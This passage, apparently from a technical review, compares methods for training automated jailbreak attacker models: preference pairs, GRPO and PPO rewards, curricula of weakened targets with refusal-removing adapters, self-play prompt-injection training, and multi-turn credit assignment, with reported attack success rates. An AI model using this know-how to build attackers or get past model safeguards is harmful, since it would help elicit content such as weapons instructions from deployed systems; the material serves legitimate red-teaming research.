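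L = −ℓ⁺ − λ log σ(log odds⁺ − log odds⁻)

Here odds = P/(1 − P), with P = e^ℓ, and λ sets the weight of the ranking term. The imitation term directly opposes any fall in the probability of the successful prompt, as in one of Razin and colleagues' remedies. They left open whether ORPO suffers from displacement. With λ = 0, ORPO trains only on successes, so a developer could measure what the failures contribute by changing only λ. JailPO, GASP and Siren also train attackers on preference pairs.

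### Building the pairs

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), the method that Limbach and colleagues propose in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, shows how much depends on the choice of pairs. Its judge gives each response a score from 0 to 1. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts across 60 goals, or about 256 per goal.
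2. For each goal, IHO takes the top 3.125% of prompts by score, about eight, and drops any that score below 0.35. The rest are the "chosen" prompts.
3. It takes the same percentage from the bottom as the "rejected" prompts.
4. It pairs the best chosen prompt with the worst rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on.
5. It trains the attacker on these pairs with DPO, checks the average judge score on new samples at intervals, and stops when the score no longer improves.

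The improved attacker then writes new prompts for the next round, for six rounds in all. Without new rounds, the gains soon end. In trials on single goals, the average score stopped improving after about 121 passes over the same pairs.

Each round yields at most about 480 pairs, so IHO discards at least 94% of the attempts, including nearly all the failures. Pairing the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest-scoring ones makes the score gap as large as the pool allows, although IHO sets no minimum gap. A large gap reduces the effect of chance. If two prompts each work 20% of the time and the developer tries each one once, there is a 32% chance that exactly one succeeds. Preference training would then rank one above the other even though they are equally good. IHO avoids some of this noise because its open-weight targets give their most likely reply instead of a random one.

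When no prompt for a goal reaches 0.35, IHO forms no pairs for that goal in that round. The attacker may still improve on that goal by learning from others, and then produce usable pairs in a later round. Lowering the threshold would bring in more goals but with weaker examples. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that another preference method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), doesn't need pairs. KTO could therefore use a goal with only failures, though it would still have no example of what works on that goal.

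"Chosen" and "rejected" don't always mean success and failure. Limbach and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it scores above 0.8, so a chosen prompt that scores 0.5 is still a failure, though a better one than the rejected prompt. IHO sets no maximum score for rejected prompts, so on an easy goal the rejected prompt may be a weaker success, in which case training makes the model less likely to produce an attack that works.

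Limbach and colleagues may have seen the effect of preferring better failures when they trained a different attacker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for three rounds. Against a target with circuit breakers, the attacker's average harm score on training goals rose from 0.073 to 0.313, but its success rate fell. They suspect the attacker had learned to ask for less harmful things, which more often produced mildly harmful answers. Its success rate rose against all the other targets they tested.

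### What IHO achieved

The main IHO attacker is a masked diffusion model, which writes a 32-token prompt by filling in blanks. There is no simple formula for the probability that it writes a given prompt, so IHO uses the sum of the log-probabilities of the blanked-out tokens instead. Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker per target on 60 goals from a public benchmark and tested each attacker on the other 40. They allowed 512 attempts per goal.

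| Target | IHO, held-out goals | Diffusion attacker without IHO training | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 53% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 68% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 65% | 30% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 50% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers | 72% | 25% | 17% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | 57% | 20% | 10% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45% | 23% | 38% |
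| Continuous adversarial training | 53% | 23% | 45% |

These targets are open models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. On the training goals, IHO matched or beat every baseline against every target except Qwen2.5-7B, where it succeeded on 87% of goals and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded on 92%. Jailbreak-R1 was the strongest baseline for most targets. Limbach and colleagues used its published weights without retraining it, so the table can't show whether ranking works better than reward training against the same target.

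They also attacked a newer commercial model, GLM-5.3-Flash, through a service with an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per goal, the attacker trained directly against this model succeeded on 85.0% of goals, compared with 92.5% for one trained against Qwen2.5-32B and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. A human check lowered the estimates, but they still showed a clear gain over the untrained attacker.

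Limbach and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-32B provided a denser training signal because it is less robust, so more of the early prompts scored well. This fits how IHO forms pairs, since a goal contributes none until some prompt reaches 0.35. But the difference between 85.0% and 92.5% is only three goals if the test covered the 40 held-out ones. The conjecture also can't extend to every weak target, because in their other transfer tests, attackers trained against weakly defended models did poorly against much more robust ones. Paulus and colleagues had also improved an imitating attacker by starting with an easier target, so the benefit of a denser signal isn't specific to ranking.

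The ablations provide more evidence about the successes than the failures. Limbach and colleagues trained attackers on single goals for one round and measured average success across score thresholds and numbers of attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.53 with 16 pairs and stayed about the same with up to 256. Raising the minimum score for chosen prompts from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the average by 0.11 on the 30 combinations of goal and target that had enough high-scoring prompts to compare.

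IHO also varied the learning rate, β and the share of prompts chosen, but never trained an attacker on the chosen prompts alone or varied the quality of the rejected prompts separately. In the first round, the rejected prompts were often empty or gibberish, while the chosen ones were usually coherent. Such pairs teach the attacker to write readable prompts, which it could also learn by imitating the chosen ones. IHO shows that an attacker trained on ranked pairs can be strong, but not how much the failures contributed.

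### Ranking success and natural wording together

Ranking can also combine several aims in one comparison. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, wanted attacks that a model would plausibly encounter in ordinary text, because these are harder to filter out and may be more useful as negative examples in training. Their attacker continues a harmless Reddit conversation, and the target, a model with no safety tuning after pre-training, continues from there. The reward for each attempt is

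α · (harm in the target's text) + ζ · (harm in both texts together) + γ · (average log-probability of the attacker's text)

The target supplies the log-probability, so the last term is higher for text that is more likely under the target. At the start of each of the three turns, the attacker generates two continuations. The target responds to both, and the continuation with the higher reward becomes x⁺. Both branches then continue, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs per conversation. The attacker trains on these pairs with IPO before generating new ones.

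Unlike IHO, this method doesn't require either attempt to succeed. An untrained attacker drew unsafe text from the target in only 2.6% of attempts, so about 95% of the first pairs would have contained no success. If both attempts are completely harmless, the more natural one is ranked higher. The attacker learns only about wording from such pairs, and γ determines how much naturalness counts compared with harm.

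IPO's bounded gap is a better reason to choose it over DPO than the one Hardy and colleagues give. A DPO attacker that kept widening the gap could lose the natural wording that the reward is meant to protect. Hardy and colleagues chose IPO because they consider DPO unsuited to rewards with several objectives, but their reward adds the objectives into a single number, and DPO could learn from the resulting pairs too.

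The trained attacker drew unsafe text from Llama-3.1-8B in 39.0% of attempts. The attacker's own text was slightly less natural than the untrained attacker's, with an average log-perplexity of 3.67 compared with 3.07 (lower is more natural). These results come from a single training run. In separate transfer tests, the same pair of models had an average harm score of 0.227, compared with 0.425 in the main comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

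The supervised baseline reached 7.4%. Hardy and colleagues had fine-tuned it on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text that tends to lead language models into toxic continuations, and not on the attacker's own successes. Their ranked attacker also received some supervision from this dataset, but it learned from its own attempts against the target too. A second baseline, AdvPrompter, which Hardy and colleagues say learned only from successful attacks, reached 5.7%, but it used a different search and objective. Neither baseline isolates the effect of ranking, because that would require a baseline trained to imitate the preferred continuations from the same pairs.

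## The case for penalising failures through reward

Reward training uses every attempt in a batch, whereas imitation uses only the successes and preference training uses only the attempts that end up in pairs. Each attempt's score determines how strongly and in which direction it changes the attacker model. An attack that nearly works can score higher than one the target flatly refuses. The developer doesn't have to set a cut-off for success or choose which failure to compare with which success.

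Reward training also keeps up with the attacker as it changes. Each round samples new attempts, so the update acts on mistakes that the attacker still makes. With a fixed pool of pairs, DPO can go on lowering the probability of a failed prompt long after the attacker has stopped writing it. In on-policy reward training, a failed prompt x turns up with probability π(x). If each failure has a weight of −b, the prompt's average contribution to the update is

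−b · π(x) ∇log π(x) = −b ∇π(x)

Penalising a failed prompt through reward lowers its probability π(x), which can't fall below zero, rather than directly minimising log π(x), which can fall without limit. The update shrinks as the prompt becomes rare. The drawback is that training has to keep querying the target model.

### What a failure does in REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, samples a prompt x, gives it a reward r and moves the weights in the direction (r − b) ∇log π(x), where b is a baseline. A failure with r = 0 changes nothing if there is no baseline, but it makes its prompt less likely if the baseline is above zero. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, however.

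Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward from the goal and the text so far. A failure gets a large penalty where the critic expected success and almost none where it expected failure. PPO also limits how far a single batch can move the attacker. For each token it computes ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the attacker wrote the prompt, and then it maximises the average of

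min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If A is negative, this expression stops changing once ρ drops below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a batch can lower the probability of a token in a failed prompt by about 20% before that token's gradient disappears. The limit matters only when the developer takes several steps on the same batch, because ρ is 1 for every token on the first step.

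GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces its critic with the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, so every token in a prompt gets the same advantage. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) prefer GRPO to PPO for training attackers. They argue that successes are sparse, and that a token-level critic can't accurately estimate variety, which is a property of whole prompts. However, sparse successes are a problem for GRPO too.

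In a group of eight attempts with two successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Algorithm, with a 25% success rate | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | +1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, baseline of 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
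| PPO, critic predicts 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, two successes in eight | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Lowering the reward for failure doesn't change the GRPO advantages. If failures score −1 instead of 0, the mean and standard deviation change too, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

In GRPO, the size of the penalty for a failed attempt depends on how many attempts in its group succeeded. If a fraction q of the group succeeds, each failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)). With one success in eight attempts, each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, the only failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore penalises a failure most on goals the attacker usually achieves, and least on the hard goals where most failures occur.

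For a single goal, these penalties don't change the average direction of the first update on a fresh batch. A group's update is √(q(1 − q)) · (S − F), where S and F are now the averages of ∇log π over the group's own successes and failures. On average, S − F points in the same direction as imitating the successes, as it did for ranking. GRPO does change the balance between goals. With groups of eight and scores of 0 or 1, it gives a goal with a 1% success rate about 1.4 times the weight of a goal with a 50% success rate. Imitation that averages over the successes within each goal gives the 1% goal about 3.9 times the weight. Choosing GRPO over imitation to favour the hardest goals would therefore be a mistake, at least with scores of 0 or 1.

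### When every attempt in a group fails

If all eight attempts fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group contributes no gradient.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common when successes are rare. At a 5% success rate, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and these groups contain about 70% of all failures. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups have no success. Larger groups help if the developer can run the extra queries. With 64 attempts per goal, fewer than 4% of groups would have no success at a 5% success rate. If only one attempt in 5,000 succeeded, about 99% of groups that size would still have none.

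This is the main limit on learning from failure alone, so developers have tried to give failures different scores or to make successes less rare.

### Scoring failures differently

Suppose a judge scores eight attempts 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a threshold of 0.5 for success. All eight are failures, but GRPO gives each zero an advantage of −0.69 and the other three advantages of +0.23, +1.15 and +2.06. The group now produces an update that makes three of the failed prompts more likely.

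The attempt that scored 0.3 gets a stronger push than either success did in the earlier group, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If seven attempts scored 0 and one scored 0.01, the last would get +2.65, the same as if it had fully succeeded. A slight inconsistency in the judge could then determine the whole update. Graded scores can also lead an attacker to settle for mildly harmful answers. Limbach and colleagues suspected this of their attacker against circuit breakers.

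Graded scores don't help if every failure gets the same grade. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scored answers from 0 to 100 but gave no credit for merely avoiding a refusal. Nearly every score was zero against a target that refused nearly everything.

Another option is to give malformed output a lower reward than a failed attack. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a team at NVIDIA gave a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed and −0.2 for output that contained no readable attack. They sampled five outputs at a time. If one is malformed and the other four are failed attacks, GRPO assigns an advantage of −2 to the malformed output and +0.5 to each failed attack. The update makes the failed attacks more likely, so the attacker learns the output format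 but nothing about the target.

The NVIDIA team also tried rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, which did worse in validation. The two schemes should have nearly the same effect under GRPO. They produce identical advantages in any group without malformed output. In a group with one malformed output, three failed attacks and one success, each failed attack gets an advantage of −0.37 under the first scheme and −0.34 under the second. The team ran each configuration only once, so the difference in validation may be due to chance.

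Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, uses a separate prompt score that can still produce an update when the target refuses every prompt in a group. The method sets this score to zero when the formatting suggests that the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself.

At a 5% success rate with groups of eight, all the attacks would fail in about two-thirds of groups, and the prompt score alone would decide the direction of the update in those groups. The attacker would mostly learn to write attacks that the judge scores highly, which may not be the ones that work on the target.

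Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers on goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as both the target and the training judge. For the final tests, a separate classifier judged attacks on held-out AdvBench goals and on HarmBench, a second benchmark. These are the HarmBench results against GPT-4.1, with one prompt per conversation:

| Attacker | ASR before training | ASR after training |
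|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The reasoning attacker initially censored itself and its reasoning score was near zero, but it overcame this after about ten training steps. Removing an attacker's refusals was not enough on its own, since a version of Qwen2.5-14B previously trained not to refuse reached only 25.5%. The attacker had to learn what worked, but the experiment doesn't isolate what it learned from failures, because the baselines weren't trained on the same successes and the ablations measured only the robustness of a target trained alongside the attacker.

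AdvGRPO is also relevant to the choice between ranking and reward. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the AdvGame team chose preference training because they found GRPO unstable when they trained an attacker and a target together. Bullwinkel's team found training stable in every AdvGRPO variant they tested, including one that summed the raw scores without normalising them separately. GRPO is therefore not always unstable, though the two teams' systems differed in many other ways.

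### Starting with easier targets

Guo and colleagues made successes more common by weakening the target. Their attacker was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which first learned by imitation from 2,000 attacks. They then trained it with GRPO in two stages:

1. On 1,000 goals, a small classifier checked whether each prompt still pursued its goal. Prompts that drifted scored 0, and the rest earned a reward that was higher for more varied prompts. This stage needed no responses from the target.
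2. On another 5,000 goals, the attacker faced three weakened copies of the target, starting with the weakest. Guo's team made the copies by fine-tuning the target on 100 harmful answers for three passes, two passes and one pass.

The first stage penalises a kind of failure that a developer can detect without querying the target. It didn't raise the success rate significantly, but it reduced the number of attempts needed for each success. The reward for variety may have contributed to this reduction.

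The fully trained attacker had an average attack success rate of 65% on HarmBench across eight target models, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. HarmBench's own classifier determined which attacks succeeded. Most of the targets date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are out of date.

When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker directly against the unweakened target, it rarely succeeded and its reward did not rise steadily. They compared this with training against weakened copies by looking at rewards during training. This measure favours the weakened copies, because an attacker gets more reward against an easier target even if it hasn't improved. The comparison supports the claim that weakening the target provides a training signal, but it doesn't test what penalising failures adds, because both versions penalised them.

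Burzyński and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made the target stop refusing. The attacker started with the adapter at full strength, which made the target easy to attack. The strength dropped by a fifth each time a group's average score reached 60 out of 100. The final stage always used the original target, with the adapter at zero strength.

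The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were Gemma-4-31B, with and without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b, which was also the judge. For each target, Burzyński and colleagues chose four goals involving chemical weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. An attacker only lightly trained not to refuse had failed in all of about 5,000 attempts at each goal, but had often succeeded against the weakened target. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each goal, with groups of 64 attempts, 400 steps and three random seeds. Only attempts that scored 100 counted as successes.

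They compared the curriculum with two alternatives. Direct training used the original target throughout. The propensity bound (PRBO), from earlier work, draws a response y from the weakened target and gives the prompt x a reward of

λ · score + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where p is the probability of the response under the original target, q is its probability under the weakened one, and λ sets the weight of the judge's score. The prompt earns more if the original target is likelier to give the same harmful response. The reward can therefore vary even when the original target never complies. Burzyński's team used a version that also samples a response from the original target and keeps the larger of the two rewards.

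| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0.4% to 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0.3% to 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% to 16% | near 0% | 26% to 61% |

The table gives the range of average ASR@1 across the four goals. The curriculum had the highest average for all twelve combinations of goal and target, although some of its runs produced no successes.

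The direct runs show how little an attacker can learn from failures when it has almost nothing to compare them with. Each run trained an attacker on 25,600 attempts. In the 24 runs against Gemma, no attacker succeeded in any of its 256 test attempts. Against Gemma without reasoning, no attempt met any of the judge's six criteria for content.

### When the attacker keeps refusing

The attacker's refusals made the problem worse. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B refused 91.8% of a held-out set of harmful requests. When Burzyński and colleagues began direct training with this model, it often kept refusing to write attacks and learned nothing. They therefore first fine-tuned the attacker on examples of compliance, which cut its refusals to 1.6%. The zeros for Gemma in the table are from direct runs that started with this fine-tuned attacker.

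GRPO can't penalise an attacker's refusals if every other attempt in the group fails too. In a group of 64, every attempt gets the same reward if the attacker always refuses, or if it writes a few real attacks that the target then refuses. Against an easy target, those few attacks succeed, so the refusals score below the group's average. This probably explains why the curriculum runs got past the attacker's refusals without a head start.

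PRBO attackers also kept refusing in the single-goal runs, even though their reward was designed to be less sparse. Burzyński and colleagues tried two changes on a goal where all three PRBO runs had failed. Giving the attacker the head start removed its refusals, but only one of three new runs produced any successful attacks. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 produced no successful attacks, and the attackers still refused often at the end of training. So for this goal, neither removing refusals nor sampling more failures reliably led to successful attacks.

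The curriculum has to be gradual. On a separate goal, Burzyński and colleagues tried lowering the adapter's strength in two steps instead of five. All three attackers reached the original target and then failed against it. Ten steps worked about as well as five. One of three runs failed when the attacker moved on at an average score of 20, while thresholds from 40 to 90 all worked.

Such a curriculum requires access to the target's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. Burzyński and colleagues also used GRPO in all their runs, so they didn't measure how much the penalties helped. An attacker that imitated its successes at each stage could have benefited from the easier targets too, as AdvPrompter did when it trained first against Vicuna.

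### Training on many goals at once

A developer who can't weaken the target can mix hard goals with easier ones. The easy goals produce successes from the start, and what the attacker learns from them may carry over to the hard ones.

Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight goals together and tested it on 39 others, again with three runs per method. Average ASR@1 on the held-out goals was:

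| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

Against gpt-oss-120b, direct training did slightly better than the curriculum, which suggests that a mixture of goals can act as a curriculum by itself. The mixture rarely did so against Gemma, where two of the three direct runs had almost no success. PRBO had been the least reliable method on gpt-oss-120b, but here it was the best on both targets. These goals were a random selection, not the hardest ones, so the higher success rates don't mean that the attackers would have solved the single-goal tasks.

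*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker on 15 goals, ranging from insults to product keys. A larger model wrote specific examples of each goal and suggestions for pursuing it, giving the attacker 36,220 different inputs. It also wrote five yes-or-no questions per goal for the judge. The targets in training were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B, and the judge was either Qwen3-8B or the target itself.

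The attacker that did best in validation raised the average attack success rate (ASR) on the 15 training goals from 33.9% to 85%, as judged by Qwen3-235B. On six unseen goals, mostly about unsafe code, its ASR was 29.4%, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model. Another attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on those six. Rule-based detectors that had played no part in training scored the unseen goals, so the gains there did not come simply from exploiting one judge.

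The baseline's 33.9% success rate also shows that the attackers already succeeded often when training began. At that rate, only about 13% of groups of five would contain no success if every input were equally hard. The experiment is good evidence that reward training works when successes are common, but it doesn't test whether the failures helped, because the team compared the trained attackers only with the untrained model and with one another.

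### GPT-Red and self-play

Training the target alongside the attacker can keep the difficulty in a useful range. As the target learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another, but it begins each round able to beat a slightly weaker version of the target. Wallace and colleagues call this self-play. One round of GPT-Red's prompt-injection training goes like this:

1. The system picks a task for the target, one of several target models, a place to insert the attack, such as a web page or a file, and a goal for the attacker.
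2. The attacker tries drafts on the target, reads the results, revises its attack and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
4. The system inserts the final attack, and the target continues its task from there.
5. The system scores both models, and reinforcement learning updates them.

The system scores only the final attack, so a failed draft costs the attacker nothing directly. The rewards depend on the kind of task:

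| Kind of task | The attacker earns reward if | The target earns reward if |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in third-party content | A valid attack achieves its goal | It ignores the attack and completes the user's task |
| A message that conflicts with higher-priority instructions | The target breaks those instructions | It keeps to them |
| A request that the target should refuse | The response is close to a maximally harmful answer | The response is far from one |

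In the first kind of task, the attacker and the target can both go unrewarded, which happens when the target ignores the attack but fails to finish its work. Requiring the target to finish matters because a target trained only to resist could learn to do nothing. In the second kind, programs check the result and the rewards are often symmetrical. The third kind uses graded rubrics, and Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content, because a target that only rephrases it has revealed nothing new.

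In a controlled self-play run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the target learned to resist and recovered as the attacker found new strategies. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did better against the target it had trained on but worse against others. The final GPT-Red run also used a range of past models up to GPT-5.5. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so the older ones probably served as easier targets.

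The closest thing to a control is the frozen GPT-5.5 that stalled on the harder data-theft tasks. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, and both attackers used the same tools against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times on the ten tasks and measured its successes as a function of tokens used. In a separate test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, so its advantage there can't be due only to its tendency to make more queries.

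These comparisons are good evidence that training improved the attacker, but they can't show that penalising failures helped, because GPT-Red also learned from its successes, across far more tasks than the frozen model had attempted. The missing control is a copy of GPT-5.5 trained on the same tasks, with the same number of fresh attempts, to imitate only the successful attacks.

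## Which part of a failed conversation to penalise

An attack can take several turns, each with one attacker prompt and the target's response. If the judge scores only the outcome, GRPO gives every turn the same advantage. In the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, each failure had an advantage of −0.58. If one of those failures lasted five turns, all five would get −0.58, including any that would have helped if the conversation had ended differently. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

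A uniform penalty does less damage than this suggests, because helpful turns also appear in successful conversations. Suppose half of the attempts at a goal include a certain turn, and that turn raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%. With a baseline of 0.3, each success has a weight of +0.7 and each failure −0.3. Most conversations with the helpful turn fail, but their average weight is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.10, compared with −0.10 for conversations without it, so training makes the turn more likely.

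This holds generally for fresh attempts, because the earlier formula for ∇p extends to conversations. If x_t is the attacker's prompt at turn t and h_t is everything that came before it,

∇p = E[r · Σ_t ∇log π(x_t | h_t)]

and every turn in the sum has the same reward r. The problem with a uniform score is noise. In the example, the weight of a single conversation with the helpful turn has a standard deviation of 0.49 around its average of 0.10. It takes about 24 such conversations for the average to be as large as its standard error. Better credit assignment could therefore save a lot of queries.

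### One score for the whole conversation

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, simplified the problem by having the attacker write all its prompts before the target replies to any of them. GRPO then treats the whole script as a single output with a single advantage. The reward depends on the target's final response:

½ · alignment · (risk + detail)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. Alignment measures how well the response matches the goal, risk measures how harmful the response is, and detail measures how specific it is. A script in the correct format earns a further point. Multiplying the rest by alignment penalises drift from the goal, as in *CHASE*.

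Removing the alignment score lowered the average ASR@1 across three targets from 67.5% to 50.4%. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to generate harmless questions. The targets never refused, and the attacker's success rate was zero.

With the full reward, the main SEMA attacker averaged 80.1% on AdvBench and 75.0% on HarmBench, so a uniform score can train a strong attacker. In a separate test with a smaller attacker, performance improved as the maximum conversation length in training rose to seven turns, then fell at ten. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model couldn't reliably write good ten-turn scripts. The drop could also have happened because credit assignment gets harder as conversations get longer, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

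Feng and colleagues also trained attackers offline, by imitating successful scripts and with DPO. Imitation averaged 31.0% on AdvBench, compared with 23.3% for DPO, but on HarmBench DPO averaged 26.8% and imitation 24.6%. They call imitation consistently stronger, and it did score higher for five of the six combinations of benchmark and target. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench, where DPO scored 39.0% and imitation 27.7%.

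### Immediate effect or final outcome

An alternative is to judge every response and reward each turn for its own result, as Siren does with preference pairs. This gives the attacker feedback at every turn, but a turn that draws a harmless response gets no credit, even if it makes a later success more likely.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, therefore reward the final response and add two process rewards, which score the turns along the way:

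- the harm score of the target's immediate response, or zero if the target refuses
- the similarity in meaning between that response and the goal, with more weight on later turns

TROJail adds the two process rewards together and standardises the result across all turns in the group. For each turn, it sums that turn's value and the values of all later turns, then adds a fraction of the sum to the outcome advantage. A turn in a failed conversation can therefore have a positive advantage. The first process reward is close to scoring each turn on its immediate effect, since a refusal would presumably get a low harm score anyway.

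Xiong and colleagues tested the rewards separately with Gemma-2-9B as the target. ASR@3 was 65.4% with the outcome reward alone, 75.5% with the harm reward added, 70.4% with the similarity reward added and 77.8% with both. The gains were much smaller on other targets. Averaging their results over three benchmarks for each target gives:

| Target | Outcome reward only (GRPO), ASR@3 | TROJail, ASR@3 |
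|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.0% | 94.3% |

These four targets all date from 2024. The ablation used the target where the process rewards helped most. The rewards made almost no difference on two of the other three.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, compared immediate and later effects more directly. Their judge scores every turn, and they split each turn's advantage in two:

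advantage at turn t = I_t + α · F_t

Immediate credit, I_t, is the GRPO advantage computed from the group's scores at turn t alone. Future credit, F_t, is the same advantage computed from the total score of all later turns. With α = 0, the attacker learns only from immediate effects. A second version omits α and standardises the total score from turn t onwards.

Neither version gives a turn credit for scores from earlier turns. Those scores are already fixed when the attacker writes its next prompt, so including them adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. Leaving out later scores does change that direction, because the attacker no longer learns to prepare for a later success.

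Park and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B attacker against Llama-3.1-8B with each rule. Their ASR@3 results, averaged over three benchmarks, were:

| Credit rule | Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate only (α = 0) | 90.6% | 87.9% | 28.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 95.9% | 96.6% | 29.1% |
| α = 1 | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.5% |
| Standardised total | 97.8% | 98.4% | 14.2% |

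Future credit clearly helped on the training target and on three of the unseen targets. On gpt-oss-20b, however, immediate-only credit succeeded twice as often as the standardised total, although Park and colleagues describe the immediate-only rule as consistently weaker.

Another variant gave every turn the final turn's score. On the training target, its ASR@3 was 97.2%, between the two per-turn rules at 96.8% (standardised total) and 98.6% (α = 1). The gap was clearer at ASR@1, where the uniform score reached 84.1% and the better per-turn rule reached 87.8%. Allowing three attempts may hide the weakness of a coarse training signal.

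However, the comparison changes more than how credit is divided. The evaluation counts a success at any turn, while the uniform score depends only on the last turn. A conversation that succeeded on turn two but ended in a refusal could be penalised in training even though the evaluation would count it as a success. A cleaner test would give every turn the total of all the scores.

### Removing one turn at a time

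*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what each turn contributed to the outcome. It replaces one of the turns before the last in a finished conversation with a note that a round is missing. It then has the target respond again to the attacker's same final prompt and checks whether the outcome changes.

| Original outcome | Outcome without the turn | Share of turns |
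|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 47.1% |
| Success | Success | 52.9% |
| Failure | Failure | 94.1% |
| Failure | Success | 5.9% |

Removing a turn from a failed conversation made the attack succeed for only 5.9% of the turns tested. The other 94.1% may still have contributed to the failure. If two turns would each have spoiled the attack, it still fails when only one is removed. The attacker's final prompt may also have caused the failure, and the test never removes it.

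The test can't identify helpful turns in failed conversations either. Removing a helpful turn from a failed conversation normally leaves it a failure, so the turn looks neutral. He et al. argue that outcome rewards give too little credit to useful turns in failed conversations. This is plausible, but the 94.1% figure isn't evidence for it. They also describe the test as only an approximation, because turns interact and a conversation with a turn removed may differ from those the target normally receives.

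### Redistributing the penalty

He and colleagues' training method, TRACE, keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation, A, and divides it unevenly among the turns:

advantage at turn t = m_t · A + refusal penalty

The multipliers m_t average one over the turns of a conversation, so reweighting leaves the average advantage unchanged. Only the refusal penalty changes it.

For a successful conversation of T turns, TRACE measures how far the judge's final score falls when it removes each turn. It standardises these falls and converts them into shares s_t that sum to one. The final turn has a multiplier of 1, and each earlier turn has

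m_t = 0.6 + 0.4 · (T − 1) · s_t

For failures, TRACE doesn't use the removal test. It compares each attacker prompt with successful conversations from an earlier GRPO run against the same target, and gives the prompt a deviation score, B_t, with two parts:

- **Harmfulness.** A classifier puts the prompt in one of three categories. If q_c is the share of successful conversations with category c at that turn, a prompt in category c scores max(0, Σq² − q_c), where the sum runs over all three categories. With shares of 78%, 14% and 8%, the sum is 0.63. A prompt in the commonest category scores 0, and one in the 14% category scores 0.49.
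- **Relevance.** The prompt's score rises if its similarity to the goal falls below the 25th percentile for successful conversations at that turn.

The multiplier is then

m_t = 0.6 + 0.4 · B_t / (average of B over the conversation)

Suppose that only turn 2 of a five-turn conversation stands out, either because it alone mattered to a success or because it alone deviated in a failure. With the advantages from the group of eight, and before any refusal penalty, the weights would be roughly:

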